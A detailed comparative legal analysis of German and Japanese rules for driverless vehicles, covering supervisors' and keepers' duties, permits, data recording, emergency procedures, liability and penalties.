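Under section 1f(1), the keeper must have the driving systems maintained regularly, ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, and arrange for compliance with all traffic rules that do not concern driving itself. The bill's wording required the keeper to perform the supervisor's tasks personally, although the memorandum allowed delegation. The committee changed the text so that the keeper only has to ensure that they are performed.

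The Bundesregierung listed rules that do not concern driving, including those on tyres, seat belts, loads, the carriage of passengers, protection against unauthorised use and the securing of broken-down vehicles. It saw no sign that a vehicle could enforce such rules by itself, even one as simple as wearing a seat belt. Because there is no driver on board to take care of them, it left the solution to the keeper, who may handle a duty personally or pass it on to the passengers, the supervisor or a third party. This flexibility suits a small shuttle as well as a large fleet, but the act alone does not specify who must set out the warning triangle after a breakdown.

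Section 13 of the ordinance covers the keeper's duties, including a departure check and a 90-day inspection. Section 14 covers the supervisor's qualifications, driving licence, training and reliability, as well as the removal of a stranded vehicle. When applying for approval of an operating area, the keeper must declare that the staff and equipment meet the requirements of both sections, and the authority may approve the area only if they do.

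For the reliability check, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the keeper to submit a certificate of good conduct and an extract from the driving licence register for the technical supervisor. The keeper must submit the same documents for themselves or for the people they have put in charge of other tasks. The supervisor must also provide an extract from the register of driver fitness, which records traffic offences. This makes sense even though the supervisor never steers the vehicle, because releasing a manoeuvre involves deciding whether it is safe to break a traffic rule.

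Manufacturers must offer training for everyone involved in running the vehicle, covering how it works and how to perform the supervisor's tasks. They must also prove that the vehicle has a sufficiently secure radio link and is protected against attacks throughout its development and service life. If they discover that someone has tampered with a vehicle or its communications, they must notify the authorities immediately and take action, such as a recall.

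### Thirteen kinds of data

A driver can give evidence after a crash. For a driverless vehicle, the keeper has to store data instead. Section 1g(1) contains thirteen items, which the following list groups by subject:

- the vehicle identification number, position, speed, and acceleration both forwards and sideways
- how often and when the automated driving function was in use, and when it was activated or deactivated
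- how often and when the supervisor released alternative manoeuvres
- commands and information that the vehicle received from outside
- system monitoring data, including the software version
- the safety systems that were switched on or off, their condition and what triggered them
- the state of the lights and the power supply
- network conditions such as delay and available bandwidth
- weather and other conditions around the vehicle

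The keeper has to record this data only when the supervisor intervenes, when there is an accident, a near miss or another conflict, when the vehicle changes lane or swerves unexpectedly, and when something disrupts the service. The German government presented this restriction as a data protection measure.

It also gave a reason for recording each item. Several manoeuvre releases close together, for example, may show that a vehicle has trouble with its route. Position data can identify a junction that causes problems, and the log of outside commands can reveal hacking. Most of these reasons concern the vehicle. The supervisor's conduct is harder to reconstruct, because the list includes the time of each release but has no separate entry for a refusal or for how long the vehicle waited. If a supervisor ignored a request for ten minutes, an investigator would have to infer the delay from the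 other records.

The KBA and the authority responsible for the operating area can demand the data when they need them for their work. They may also collect the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. They must delete everything once they no longer need it, and no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service. The KBA can pass data that do not identify anybody to universities, research institutes and public authorities for purposes such as accident research.

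In response to a request from the Bundesrat, the Bundestag committee gave accident victims their own right to information. They can ask the keeper for the stored data they need for a claim, such as whether the supervisor had released a manoeuvre when the accident happened. To get the data, they have to make it credible, but not prove, that the vehicle was involved. The committee chose the keeper as the source of the data because it thought a victim could find the keeper more easily than the supervisor.

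### The dispute of 2021

Hardly anyone in the Bundestag opposed driverless vehicles in principle, but the parties argued about details that the bill left open, several of which concerned the supervisor. On 3 May 2021 the transport committee heard eight experts, including Martin Schmitz of the public transport association VDV, Marion Jungbluth of the consumer federation vzbv, Walter Eichendorf of the German Road Safety Council, and researchers from the German Aerospace Center and the Fraunhofer Society.

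The bill left the disputed question of supervisors' qualifications to the ordinance, along with the number of vehicles per supervisor. The liberal FDP supported the bill but feared that excessive requirements would make services impractical. In a motion printed in the Bundestag report, it asked for proportionate rules that would let people build on skills they already had, and it named bus drivers as a group whose jobs the technology threatened. The party added that various experts at the hearing had made the same demands.

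A bus driver knows how to calm passengers and judge a gap in oncoming traffic, which is much of what the supervisor's duties call for. But drivers learn to judge gaps from behind a windscreen, with peripheral vision and a feel for their own speed. A supervisor has to do it from whatever the vehicle transmits, perhaps moments after turning to that vehicle for the first time that day. Someone with a technical background may understand a sensor warning better than a bus driver would, but may be less able to judge what is happening on the road.

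Another argument concerned private cars. The government had designed the rules around shuttles and delivery vehicles, and its cost estimate assumed that no private citizens would be keepers of driverless vehicles in the foreseeable future. But according to the Greens, the government had confirmed that the bill applied to private keepers too. A private keeper would have to arrange a technical supervisor, maintenance, data storage and approval of the roads.

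The car industry agreed. In its *Stellungnahme Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021), the manufacturers' association VDA considered it self-evident that the duties of keepers and supervisors of shuttles could not sensibly apply to privately owned "dual-mode" cars, which a person can drive or leave to the system. It was thinking particularly of automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a garage. Some of these systems rely entirely on sensors in the building, which would leave a supervisor little vehicle data to assess.

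The VDA saw a possible solution in section 1h, which lets manufacturers sell cars with a dormant automated function and activate it later with special approval from the KBA. The government's memorandum gave this reading some support by citing valet parking as an example of a function that could control a vehicle without a technical supervisor. The Greens wanted to limit the act to commercial keepers and draft a separate law for private ones, with its own rules on liability and data protection. The Left wanted to concentrate on public transport and objected that the bill did not exclude private use.

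The parties also disagreed about liability. The FDP asked the government to clarify the position of the individuals working as supervisors. The Greens argued that the manufacturer and the technical supervision should bear more of the responsibility, because keepers and users could neither see into the technology nor influence it. The far-right AfD considered liability for the driving software the central question and thought the bill had failed to settle it. The Christian Democrats replied that liability would always be a matter of insurance in the end. The act required keepers to insure the supervisor as well as the vehicle.

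The FDP and the Greens were also uneasy about relying on manufacturers' declarations, and wanted independent inspectors to examine vehicles before the KBA licensed them. The ordinance later allowed the KBA to commission such inspectors but did not require it to. The Greens also wanted manufacturers to build vehicles that would not permanently transmit personal data about supervisors, keepers and passengers back to the company.

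The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats saw the bill mainly as a way to move the technology from the laboratory into service. The government believed that waiting for European rules would put Germany's lead at risk. The Left doubted the urgency and expected the technology to need at least another 15 years. On 19 May the committee approved the amended bill with the votes of the coalition and the FDP. The AfD and the Left voted against it, and the Greens abstained. The coalition voted down the motions of the FDP and the Greens, leaving the ministry to set the supervisor's qualifications. Section 1l required the ministry to evaluate the new rules after the end of 2023 and, if necessary, again by 2030.

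## 2022 and 2023: Japan creates the operation supervisor

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act in April 2022, nine months after Germany. The new Articles 75-12 to 75-29 let companies with a permit run Level 4 vehicles without a driver, and require an operation supervisor for every such service. Lower-level rules set out the details, and the public could comment on the drafts until 26 November 2022, according to the legal directory Legal 500. The system took effect on 1 April 2023, and Eiheiji received the first permit on 11 May, according to Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2023).

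The police administer these permits, so much of the practical detail is in their internal instructions. In May 2023, the Kagoshima police issued a 36-page circular on how officers should interpret the new articles.

### Operation without driving

The amendment calls driverless Level 4 operation "specified automated operation" (*tokutei jidō unkō*) and excludes it from the legal definition of driving. The vehicle must be on a public road, with its automated system working within its approved conditions. If the vehicle leaves those conditions or develops a defect that makes it unfit for the road, the system must immediately bring it to a safe stop without human help.

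The definition also excludes any vehicle with a person who operates its controls in response to the road, the traffic and the state of the vehicle. That person is driving and has all the duties of a driver. Under the Kagoshima circular, a person on standby to take the controls when necessary is also a driver, even if they never touch them, and whether they sit in the vehicle or in a control room. A Level 4 bus on a test run with a safety driver is therefore being driven. If an operation supervisor's job includes stepping in to steer or brake during the trip, the trip is not specified automated operation.

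### Two approvals

A company needs one approval for the vehicle's automated system and another for the service.

The first comes from the transport ministry or one of its regional bureaus. As City-Yuwa explain, the Road Transport Vehicle Act sets safety standards for vehicles and their equipment, including automated driving equipment. If the system meets them, the ministry issues a document stating the conditions for its use, such as place, weather and speed. The act has one definition covering both Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but the ministry separated them in its technical standards in January 2023.

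A vehicle with only this approval still needs a driver, according to a November 2023 presentation on staffing Level 4 services by Shin Kato of the research institute AIST. The transport ministry and the police had checked the presentation. The vehicle can run without a driver only when the company also has a permit for specified automated operation.

The prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees its police, issues the permit. A route that crosses a prefectural border needs a permit from each commission. The police examine the application on the commission's behalf. In Saitama, under an April 2023 police procedure, a division at police headquarters handles every application, works through a checklist and visits the route and the control room.

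Permits for specified automated operation have no expiry date, unlike the road-use permits for the earlier trials. But most changes to the service, including adding a vehicle, need the commission's approval. Replacing a vehicle with another of the same model requires only advance notice. A company that wants to open a second route elsewhere in the prefecture can apply to change its existing plan instead of starting again.

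### The operation plan

Anyone applying for a permit has to submit an operation plan. The National Police Agency published a guide to filling in the application in June 2024, and the Kagoshima circular gives examples of what officers should accept. The plan covers:

- the vehicles and the conditions attached to their automated system
- the route, for instance drawn on a map
- the days and times of operation, where a timetable will do but "daytime" is too vague
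- the passengers or goods, so that a mobile shop, for example, would list what it sells
- the weather in which the service will run
- any special road features the vehicle needs, such as a guide wire, and how much a stopped vehicle would hold up other traffic until staff reached it
- the address and telephone number of the control room
- the training of staff, including who teaches them and how often
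- how the company designates its supervisors and on-site responders, and how many people it has available
- where the supervisor works, the shift system and the specifications of the monitoring equipment
- the equipment, staff and procedure for each duty that may arise after the vehicle stops

The last item requires a company to plan for emergencies by stating where its staff will wait, what they will travel in and what they will do on arrival.

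Some vehicles get their automated system after they leave the factory. For these vehicles, the ministry's document doesn't prove that a particular vehicle has the system, so the police ask for photographs of the system and its cameras and sensors.

### Five criteria and the mayor's opinion

The commission assesses the plan against five criteria. The first two concern the vehicle, which must be capable of specified automated operation and must stay within its approved conditions if the company follows the plan. For example, a cart that needs a guide wire cannot have a route along a street without one. Sudden storms and unexpected roadworks do not count against the applicant. The commission must consult the transport ministry on these two criteria, so the police do not have to assess the technology alone.

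Under the third criterion, the company and its staff must be likely to carry out their legal duties smoothly and reliably. Most of the questions about the supervisor fall under this criterion.

The fourth rules out services that would seriously disrupt other traffic. A vehicle can obey every rule and still do this if it keeps stopping, blocks the road for a long time or drives very slowly on a busy street. The police may accept a vehicle that travels well below the speed limit for safety, if the disruption is no worse than people would generally tolerate.

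The fifth criterion goes beyond safety and traffic flow. It requires the service to carry people or goods in a way that makes life more convenient for local residents or improves their welfare. The Kagoshima police explain that even an acceptable service will delay other road users to some extent, so the people who put up with it should benefit. A company can show this benefit with passenger numbers from an earlier trial, a place in the local public transport plan or an agreement with existing bus operators. A private owner who only wanted to ride to work probably could not meet this criterion, so Japan largely avoided the German dispute over private keepers.

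The commission must ask the mayor of each municipality on the route about the fifth criterion, because mayors should know whether people need the service. It must consider any objection but may still grant the permit. It can also consult the prefectural governor, academics, residents' associations, the chamber of commerce and the road authority. The road authority's opinion is particularly useful when a vehicle relies on something like a buried guide wire, since the operator needs advance notice of repairs.

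After granting a permit, the commission publishes the company's name, the route, the operating times and, normally, the results of the consultation. One purpose is to let people who usually take that road choose another.

The commission may also attach conditions, some of which cover small duties a driver would have had. Saitama's standard list requires the permit holder to take steps to make passengers wear seat belts, prevent them from opening doors dangerously and keep the vehicle from carrying too many people.

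### In the control room or on board

The permit holder decides whether the operation supervisor works on board or at a control post with the necessary equipment. If the supervisor is on board, the law requires neither remote-monitoring equipment nor an on-site responder. This is simpler to set up, but every vehicle then needs at least one member of staff.

The equipment must constantly receive the vehicle's position and clear pictures and sound from inside and all around it, in real time. The supervisor needs a screen or projector, loudspeakers or headphones, and a way to talk to people in the vehicle and outside it. The rules also require protection against cyberattacks, and the police look for ordinary precautions such as firewalls, up-to-date software and antivirus programs.

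No particular image resolution is required, as long as the pictures and sound are good enough for the supervisor to do the job. According to the Kagoshima circular, the rule requires constant reception but not constant display, so a supervisor can leave a screen blank until something happens. In this respect the Japanese supervisor is closer to the German one than the phrase "remote monitoring" suggests.

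If the pictures, sound, position data or voice connection fail, the equipment must alert the supervisor immediately. A serious delay or a marked loss of quality also counts as a failure. The company sets the alert thresholds, and the police check whether they are suitable. The supervisor must end the automated operation as soon as they become aware of a fault, so the police expect the control for this to be within easy reach.

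This safeguard may fail if the radio link is down altogether, because a command to stop may not reach the vehicle. German law requires an automatic stop in that case, as the Japanese trial criteria did. Japan's permit rules on monitoring equipment make the supervisor responsible for stopping the vehicle, but a careful operator would also want it to stop automatically.

The equipment has to record the pictures, sound, position data, conversations and fault alerts that pass through it. Police officers must make sure that it stores these as the control room received them, since the images may be worse than those the vehicle's own cameras captured. After an accident, investigators can then establish what the supervisor could see and hear. The German data list doesn't expressly include such images. Japan set no minimum storage period, so the police have to agree one with the company or set one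 as a condition of the permit.

Other road users must be able to tell that nobody is driving. The vehicle carries a sign at the front and rear with the words 自動運行中 ("automated operation in progress"), readable from a normal following distance. The sign must switch on and off with the automated system, so it cannot be a sticker.

### Monitoring, and what happens when the vehicle stops

Under Article 75-21, a supervisor in a control room has to monitor only whether the remote-monitoring equipment is working, and must end the operation if it is not. The International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences (IATSS), a Japanese research body, has described this duty in two ways. A chapter on road traffic law in one of its books refers to monitoring the automated driving system itself, while its 2026 guidelines on Level 4 vehicles refer to monitoring the equipment, which is also how the police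 describe the duty.

The difference matters if a vehicle starts to behave strangely while its cameras and radio link are working. Under the police interpretation, the supervisor has no express duty to notice the behaviour. Like German law, the Japanese law relies on the vehicle to detect the problem and stop.

Most of the supervisor's other duties begin when automated operation has ended on a road, whether because of bad weather, a fault or a collision. The supervisor then has to check whether anything calls for action. The Kagoshima police expect six questions to come up:

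- Is a police officer giving orders to the vehicle or the supervisor?
- Is an ambulance, fire engine or other emergency vehicle approaching or already nearby?
- Is the vehicle illegally parked?
- Has there been an accident?
- Is the vehicle on a level crossing?
- Is it on a motorway or its hard shoulder?

### Police officers and emergency vehicles

The supervisor must get the vehicle to comply with a police officer's order. If an emergency vehicle needs to pass, the supervisor must make sure the stopped vehicle does not obstruct it.

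How the supervisor does this depends on the operation plan. The company may send someone from a depot to drive the vehicle out of the way, and the police check whether that person would arrive quickly and know what to do. That may be good enough when an officer wants a bus moved before a parade, but even a few minutes is a long time for an ambulance stuck behind the bus in a narrow street. A licensed supervisor on board, or someone able to drive the vehicle remotely, could respond faster.

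### Accidents and the on-site responder

After an accident, a supervisor in a control room must notify the nearest fire service, which also runs ambulances in Japan, and send the on-site responder (*genba sochi gyōmu jisshisha*) to the scene. The supervisor must also tell the police when and where the accident happened, how many people were killed or injured, how serious the injuries are, what is damaged, what the vehicles were carrying and what has been done so far. The supervisor has to get much of this information from the cameras or by talking to people there, which is one reason the equipment must transmit voices from outside the vehicle.

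On arrival, the on-site responder must clear hazards such as wreckage or a spilled load from the road. The rules set no deadline for arriving. The police instead assess the travel time from the responder's base to any point on the route against the amount of traffic, because debris does more harm on busier roads.

An on-board supervisor has to do all of this without a responder. Under Article 75-23, they have essentially the same duties that drivers and crew have in any accident, including helping the injured.

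For a remote service, the Kagoshima circular does not list first aid among the duties of the supervisor or the responder. The supervisor calls for professional help, and the police can require, as a condition of the permit, that the company ask passengers to assist. This arrangement is not unreasonable, since an ambulance may well arrive before the responder does. But a human driver would already be at the scene. If an empty delivery vehicle hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to rely on passers-by until the ambulance comes.

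The responder's legal task is limited to accidents. For an illegally parked vehicle or one stuck in snow, the company can send any trained staff member or call a tow truck, if the plan provides for it.

### Moving a stopped vehicle

A vehicle that performs an emergency stop cannot always stop where parking is legal. The supervisor must then immediately have it parked properly or moved elsewhere. Japan's penalty for abandoned vehicles does not apply, because it covers vehicles whose driver has left them and this one had no driver. The police accept this gap because the supervisor's duty should end the illegal parking quickly.

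The duties are stricter on a level crossing. The supervisor has to warn the railway or the police at once and get the vehicle off the tracks. A control room therefore needs a telephone line to the railway company, while a vehicle with an on-board supervisor has to carry flares or something similar. Staff can push the vehicle clear by hand or have it towed.

On a motorway, the supervisor must warn the traffic behind and have the vehicle removed promptly. An on-board supervisor puts out a warning sign, while a remote one switches on a warning device at the back of the vehicle from the control room. The German act makes the keeper responsible for arranging such measures, whereas the Japanese rules require the device and specify who operates it.

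The special duties for level crossings and motorways do not apply if somebody can drive the vehicle away immediately. This may be possible when the supervisor is on board with the right licence and the vehicle has stopped only because it left its approved conditions.

### Who may do the job

The rules set three requirements for an operation supervisor:

1. The supervisor must not have lost the sight of both eyes or the hearing of both ears.
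2. They must be able to use the equipment that the plan requires. If it has hand-operated controls, for example, the police may check that the supervisor has full use of both arms.
3. Nothing else may prevent them from performing their duties properly.

The rules do not expressly require supervisors to have a driving licence, technical training or experience. Remote operators in the trials all needed a licence, so the change may help companies recruit supervisors who have never driven a bus.

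Anyone who drives the vehicle after automated operation has ended needs a licence. If the plan gives this task to the supervisor, the police check under the third requirement that the supervisor holds a licence suited to the type of vehicle and its purpose. This applies whether the supervisor drives from inside the vehicle or from the control room. If the plan gives the task to a colleague, only the colleague needs the licence. Supervisors with otherwise identical jobs may therefore need different qualifications, depending on how their employers recover stranded vehicles.

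The law sets no qualifications for on-site responders. The police only check that they can get to an accident and make the road safe.

Training has to make up for the modest entry requirements. The permit holder must teach everyone involved in the service the relevant law, the plan, the procedures they are responsible for and how to use the equipment. Supervisors also learn the specifications of the automated system. The instructor must know the subject well, and the police judge whether the planned training is long enough and repeated often enough. There is no fixed syllabus or national examination, so standards may differ between prefectures.

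Supervisors and responders don't have to be employees of the permit holder. A company can choose them from a rota or hire another firm to supply them. If it does either, the Kagoshima police require, as a condition of the permit, a written record of who was on duty and when. This partly addresses the Bundestag committee's worry about outsourced supervisors, although the permit rules let the police, not the victim, demand to see the record.

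### A second role under transport law

The operation supervisor takes over only the driver's duties under the Road Traffic Act. In 2022 a panel at the transport ministry (MLIT) considered who should perform the driver's tasks under the separate rules for bus, taxi and haulage companies. According to its draft report, companies should be able to use automated vehicles while keeping their services as safe as before.

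At the panel's third meeting, in December 2022, officials proposed a new staff role for the work that drivers do besides driving. The person would inspect the vehicle before departure, report at roll call, care for passengers after an accident, check how freight is loaded and keep records of the trip. They could work on board or remotely, under the instructions of the company's operations manager. They would not need a driving licence or the alcohol check for drivers, unless they were to drive the vehicle after automated operation ended.

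One member asked why the job involved more than a bus conductor's. According to the minutes, the officials replied that a conductor works alongside a driver, who inspects the vehicle and has many other duties, and that somebody still has to do this work when there is no driver.

The ministry gave the role its final name, specified automated operation safety staff (*tokutei jidō unkō hoan'in*), in time for the start of the permit system. The term appears in a notice of 31 March 2023 on alternatives to face-to-face roll calls, the checks transport companies make on their drivers around each shift. The notice covers drivers and safety staff in both passenger and freight transport, and an amendment in June 2026 did not change this.

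The supervisor and the safety staff answer to different authorities. The supervisor's duties are mainly to other road users and the police, while the safety staff look after the vehicle, the passengers and the freight. Both may work on board or remotely, so a small operator has a reason to give both jobs to one person. After a crash, that person would have to reassure the passengers while reporting the crash to the police and the fire service.

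### Who is the driver?

Japan assigned nearly all of a driver's duties without saying who the driver is. In 2020, the legal scholar Takeyoshi Imai had listed the concept of the driver first among the unsolved problems of automated vehicles and traced it to the Geneva Convention. The IATSS chapter argues that the 2022 amendment avoided the problem by changing a word. Specified automated operation is still conceptually driving, but the act calls it "operation" (*unkō*) instead of "driving" (*unten*), so it does not have to identify a driver. The chapter adds that Japanese academics have shown little interest in the question.

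The chapter's own candidate for the driver is the permit holder. The supervisor and the on-site responder can be regarded as messengers through whom the permit holder controls the vehicle. On this view, Japan may have legalised remote driving by a company without calling it that. But the chapter also gives the case for the opposite conclusion, that if the automated system brings the vehicle to a safe stop without the supervisor's involvement, this is genuine Level 4 and there is no driver. It leaves the question open until lawyers have a clearer idea of what a remote driver is.

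The answer affects whether Japan is complying with its treaty obligations. A country can define driving as it likes in its own legislation, but this changes its obligations under a treaty only if the treaty allows it, which the amended Vienna Convention does and the Geneva Convention does not. According to the chapter, a system like the German one strictly speaking conflicts with Japan's obligations, but an understanding among the Geneva parties, for instance in a resolution, might still support a more generous interpretation.

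The IATSS guidelines of 2026 raise the problem again. In their example, a supervisor learns that a tsunami is about to hit the coastal road where a vehicle is travelling. The vehicle is working normally, and nothing in its operation requires it to stop. The guidelines find no answer in the act as to whether the supervisor may stop it or send it inland. They argue that if the supervisor may do so, the person who makes the decisive choice in an emergency might really be the driver. Similarly, they argue that a supervisor on board who frequently takes over by hand could count as a driver, and the service as Level 2, regardless of its permit.

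The police can answer at least part of this by asking whether it is somebody's role to operate the controls in response to the traffic. A supervisor who frequently takes over has that role, so the police and the guidelines would probably agree there. Stopping the vehicle in the tsunami example probably would not count as driving. The law requires the supervisor to end the operation when the monitoring equipment fails and does not treat that as driving, so it would be odd if using the same control to save lives did count. However, an employer who expected supervisors to use it whenever the road looked dangerous would turn them back into standby drivers.

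Sending the vehicle inland is harder to reconcile with the permit, because the plan fixes the route. Somebody would probably have to take control and drive, and would then legally be the driver. Companies would do well to include such emergencies in their plans and training, so that supervisors don't hesitate when a wave is approaching.

There is also a good argument for not naming a driver, since the person named would take on duties that make sense only for someone at the wheel, such as not braking suddenly without good reason. Under the amendment, rules addressed to drivers do not apply to specified automated operation. If a vehicle does brake this way, the police treat it as a sign that the automated system may not meet the safety standards, and they can act against the permit holder. This puts the pressure on the company that chose and maintains the vehicle, rather than on an employee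 who couldn't have prevented the braking.

This does not settle the treaty question, and it leaves a gap in criminal law. The IATSS chapter gives the example of a supervisor who is too drunk to monitor the service, and someone is killed as a result. Japan's offences of dangerous and negligent driving apply only to drivers, so prosecutors would have to rely on the general law of negligence. According to the chapter, legislators probably had not thought this through.

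## When something goes wrong: who must act, who pays and who can be punished

German and Japanese law both assign a driver's duties to different parties before a vehicle leaves the depot. The table shows how this works in four ordinary events and where the two laws differ. In each case, the vehicle has no staff on board and its supervisor is in a control room.

| Event | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
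| A lorry blocks the lane, and passing it means crossing a solid line | The vehicle stops and proposes a way round. The technical supervisor releases the manoeuvre if it is safe. The keeper stores the data. | There is no manoeuvre release. If automated operation ends, the operation supervisor has the vehicle parked properly or moved. The permit holder provides the staff and equipment for this. |
| The radio link drops | The vehicle stops by itself. The supervisor contacts the passengers and arranges to make the traffic safe. The keeper ensures that somebody secures the vehicle. | The monitoring equipment alerts the supervisor, who must end automated operation at once. The permit holder provides equipment that gives this alert. |
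| A police officer waves the vehicle on | The vehicle obeys, or stops and asks for help. The supervisor can release or specify a manoeuvre. The keeper ensures that a supervisor is available. | Once automated operation has ended, the supervisor must get the vehicle to comply. The permit holder needs a way to move it. |
| The vehicle injures a pedestrian | The vehicle stops. The supervisor contacts the passengers, arranges to make the traffic safe and calls for help if necessary. The keeper stores the data and gives the victim access. | The supervisor calls the fire service, reports to the police and sends the on-site responder. The permit holder must have a responder ready. |

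### Where the two laws differ

The two laws differ most on what happens when a lane is blocked. German law provides for such obstructions and lets the supervisor deal with them remotely. Steven Kleemann and Clemens Arzt, writing in the law journal RAW (2021), wondered whether this was realistic. The vehicle must repeat the whole release procedure at every obstacle it cannot lawfully pass and, as they read the act, check the manoeuvre again before moving. On a street with five double-parked vans, a bus might stop five times with its hazard lights on.

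In Japan, the vehicle can pass the lorry by itself if traffic rules and its approved conditions allow this, and otherwise it waits. A company might like its supervisors to approve such manoeuvres, as in Germany, but the law might then treat them as drivers. The Kagoshima circular's definition of driving was written with steering and braking in mind, so it is debatable whether approving a proposed manoeuvre on a screen would count.

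When the radio link drops, German law relies on the vehicle to stop itself, whereas Japanese law relies on the supervisor to stop it. The German rule is safer in theory, but Kleemann and Arzt found it unclear how soon the vehicle had to react. A vehicle that stops at every brief dropout will be a nuisance where coverage is patchy, but if it may drive on for a while, nobody can deactivate it from outside until the link returns. They also pointed out that a manufacturer must prove that the link is secure, although its quality depends partly on a mobile network that someone else runs.

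The supervisor's duty to contact the passengers without delay is also hard to fulfil when the link has just failed, which is another reason to have a second connection.

Software may struggle with a police officer's hand signals. In March 2021 the Bundesrat (2021) asked to add a technical requirement on police signs and instructions. The requirements in force, as listed by the Bundestag's research service, do not include one. The vehicle must still obey traffic rules, including those on officers' signals. If it cannot interpret a signal, it has reached a system limit and must stop. The supervisor can then speak to the officer and specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out itself.

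In Japan, the supervisor has no express duty to step in while the vehicle is still operating, even if the vehicle does not recognise the signal. Once it has stopped, the company may have to send someone across town to drive it away, unless the company can drive it remotely. A German supervisor can resolve the same problem in a minute at a screen.

Japanese law is more specific than German law about whom the supervisor must call and send after an accident. In Germany, only the government's memorandum mentions an emergency call. Kleemann and Arzt asked which authorities the supervisor must contact, and whether the duty goes beyond eCall, the EU system that makes a car dial 112 automatically after a serious crash. The duty has to go further to cover an injured pedestrian, because eCall mainly reacts to crashes violent enough to endanger the people inside the car.

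The duties also begin at different moments, in Germany when the vehicle enters the minimal-risk condition and in Japan when the accident happens. In Germany, driving on after an accident would break traffic law, so the vehicle has to stop, but it can do so only if it has detected the accident. If it brushes against a pedestrian without detecting the contact, none of the German supervisor's four listed duties applies. The Japanese rule is better for the pedestrian in principle, but a supervisor who doesn't know about the accident will not call an ambulance in either country.

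### Germany: the keeper pays, even without fault

In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper liable for any injury or damage that the vehicle causes in operation, whether or not anyone was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to find out who or what made the mistake. The only exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event from outside. According to the research service, a technical defect or an error by the automated system does not normally qualify, because it is part of the ordinary risk of running the vehicle.

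Strict liability does not normally apply to a vehicle that cannot exceed 20 km/h on level ground, an exception that might have covered some small shuttles. The government's 2021 bill removed this exception for vehicles in autonomous operation, and made the same change for trailers. A shuttle this slow is therefore subject to strict liability while it drives itself, but not while a person drives it.

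The bill also extended the higher liability caps for Level 3 systems to driverless operation. The keeper's strict liability for one accident is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary limits. These caps do not apply to fault-based claims under the Civil Code, so a victim with very large losses may still have a reason to prove that a person was at fault.

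In practice an insurer usually pays. Every vehicle must have liability insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer without waiting for a long dispute about fault. For a driverless vehicle, the keeper's policy must also cover the technical supervisor. Without this rule, a supervisor who made one bad decision might have faced a claim for the cost of a victim's lifelong care.

A technical supervisor is harder to hold liable than a driver. After an ordinary accident, German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves that they took proper care. The research service explains that this presumption does not apply to technical supervisors. They are liable only under section 823 of the Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful harm, and the claimant has to prove that they negligently or deliberately breached a duty.

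Suppose a supervisor releases a manoeuvre and the vehicle hits a motorcycle. The motorcyclist must show that a careful supervisor would have refused, either because the data revealed the danger or because they were too poor for a safe decision. This is hard to prove for someone who has never seen the control room, even with a right to the stored data. But the presumption against drivers makes sense because they control the car throughout the journey, and a supervisor who saw three camera images and a proposed route did not have that control.

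It is less clear whether the keeper also answers for a supervisor's mistake. Kleemann and Arzt noted that a supervisor to whom the keeper has delegated the job could fall into either of two categories of helper under the Civil Code. In one, the helper's fault counts as the keeper's own if the keeper already owes the victim a duty, for example under a contract with a passenger. In the other, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that they chose and supervised the helper carefully. This makes no difference to most victims, since the keeper is strictly liable anyway, but it could matter when the losses exceed the caps.

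The insurer may then try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The research service considers the market's biggest remaining liability problems to be how insurers and manufacturers divide responsibility and how German law fits with the new European rules on AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. That should make it easier to claim for a software defect, but someone still has to show that the defect existed.

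### Germany: fines and prosecution

Punishment is harder to arrange than compensation because it requires a person who did something wrong. ACE (2023), a German motoring club, asked at the annual conference on traffic law who is responsible when an autonomous vehicle commits a regulatory offence or even a crime. If a minibus runs a red light because its software misread the signal, neither a driver nor the supervisor has ignored the light.

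Authorities can, however, fine supervisors for their own breaches. The 2021 bill allowed fines for breaking the ordinance on driverless vehicles, including its rules on operating areas, data storage and the release of manoeuvres. The ordinance's scope clause, reproduced by the online reference work Verkehrslexikon, covers duties for manufacturers, keepers and supervisors. The bill set no direct fine for breaching the supervisor's four duties in the act, so an authority can fine a supervisor only where the ordinance makes the particular breach an offence.

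The authorities can also withdraw the vehicle's licence or the approval for its operating area, which stops the service even while an appeal is pending. A company with fifty vehicles has far more to lose from this than from a fine.

If someone dies or is injured, the general criminal law applies. Negligent killing carries up to five years in prison or a fine, and negligent bodily injury up to three years or a fine. A prosecutor must prove that a particular person failed to take the necessary care and that this caused the harm, so nobody is guilty if everyone took reasonable care. The supervisor is an obvious suspect if they approved a dangerous manoeuvre or ignored a warning. A mechanic who skipped an inspection, or an engineer who knew about a dangerous fault, could also be guilty.

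### Japan: compensation by the operator

Japan's rules on compensation differ from Germany's but lead to a similar result. Under the Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents, the person who runs a vehicle for their own benefit is liable when its operation kills or injures someone. For a driverless service, this will normally be the company that runs it. The company can avoid liability only by proving that it and any driver took proper care, that the victim or another third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no structural defect or malfunction.

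The third requirement matters most here. If a software fault caused the accident, the company cannot prove that the vehicle was free of defects, so it has to pay even if it could not have discovered the fault. If a pedestrian suddenly ran out from behind a van and the vehicle worked perfectly, the company may owe nothing. In Germany the keeper would still be liable in principle, although a court could reduce the compensation because the pedestrian was careless.

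In 2018 a study group at the transport ministry recommended keeping this system for vehicles up to Level 4 and looking for ways to help insurers recover money from manufacturers. The act does not cover property damage. For that, and for claims against a supervisor personally, the victim has to rely on the Civil Code and normally has to prove fault.

City-Yuwa notes that the compensation act also makes insurance compulsory. The compulsory policy pays at most ¥30 million for a death and ¥40 million for the most severe permanent disabilities, which may be much less than a court awards. The Kagoshima police therefore advise permit holders to take out voluntary insurance as well, and can make this a condition of the permit if they consider it necessary for traffic safety. Unlike German law, the permit rules do not expressly require a policy that covers the supervisor.

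### Japan: orders, suspension and loss of the permit

If the permit holder or its staff break the law in connection with the service, the public safety commission can order the company to put things right and to stop operating until it has done so. The offence can be unrelated to automated driving. The Kagoshima circular gives as examples breaches of the rules for passenger transport companies and of the rules on off-street parking spaces for vehicles.

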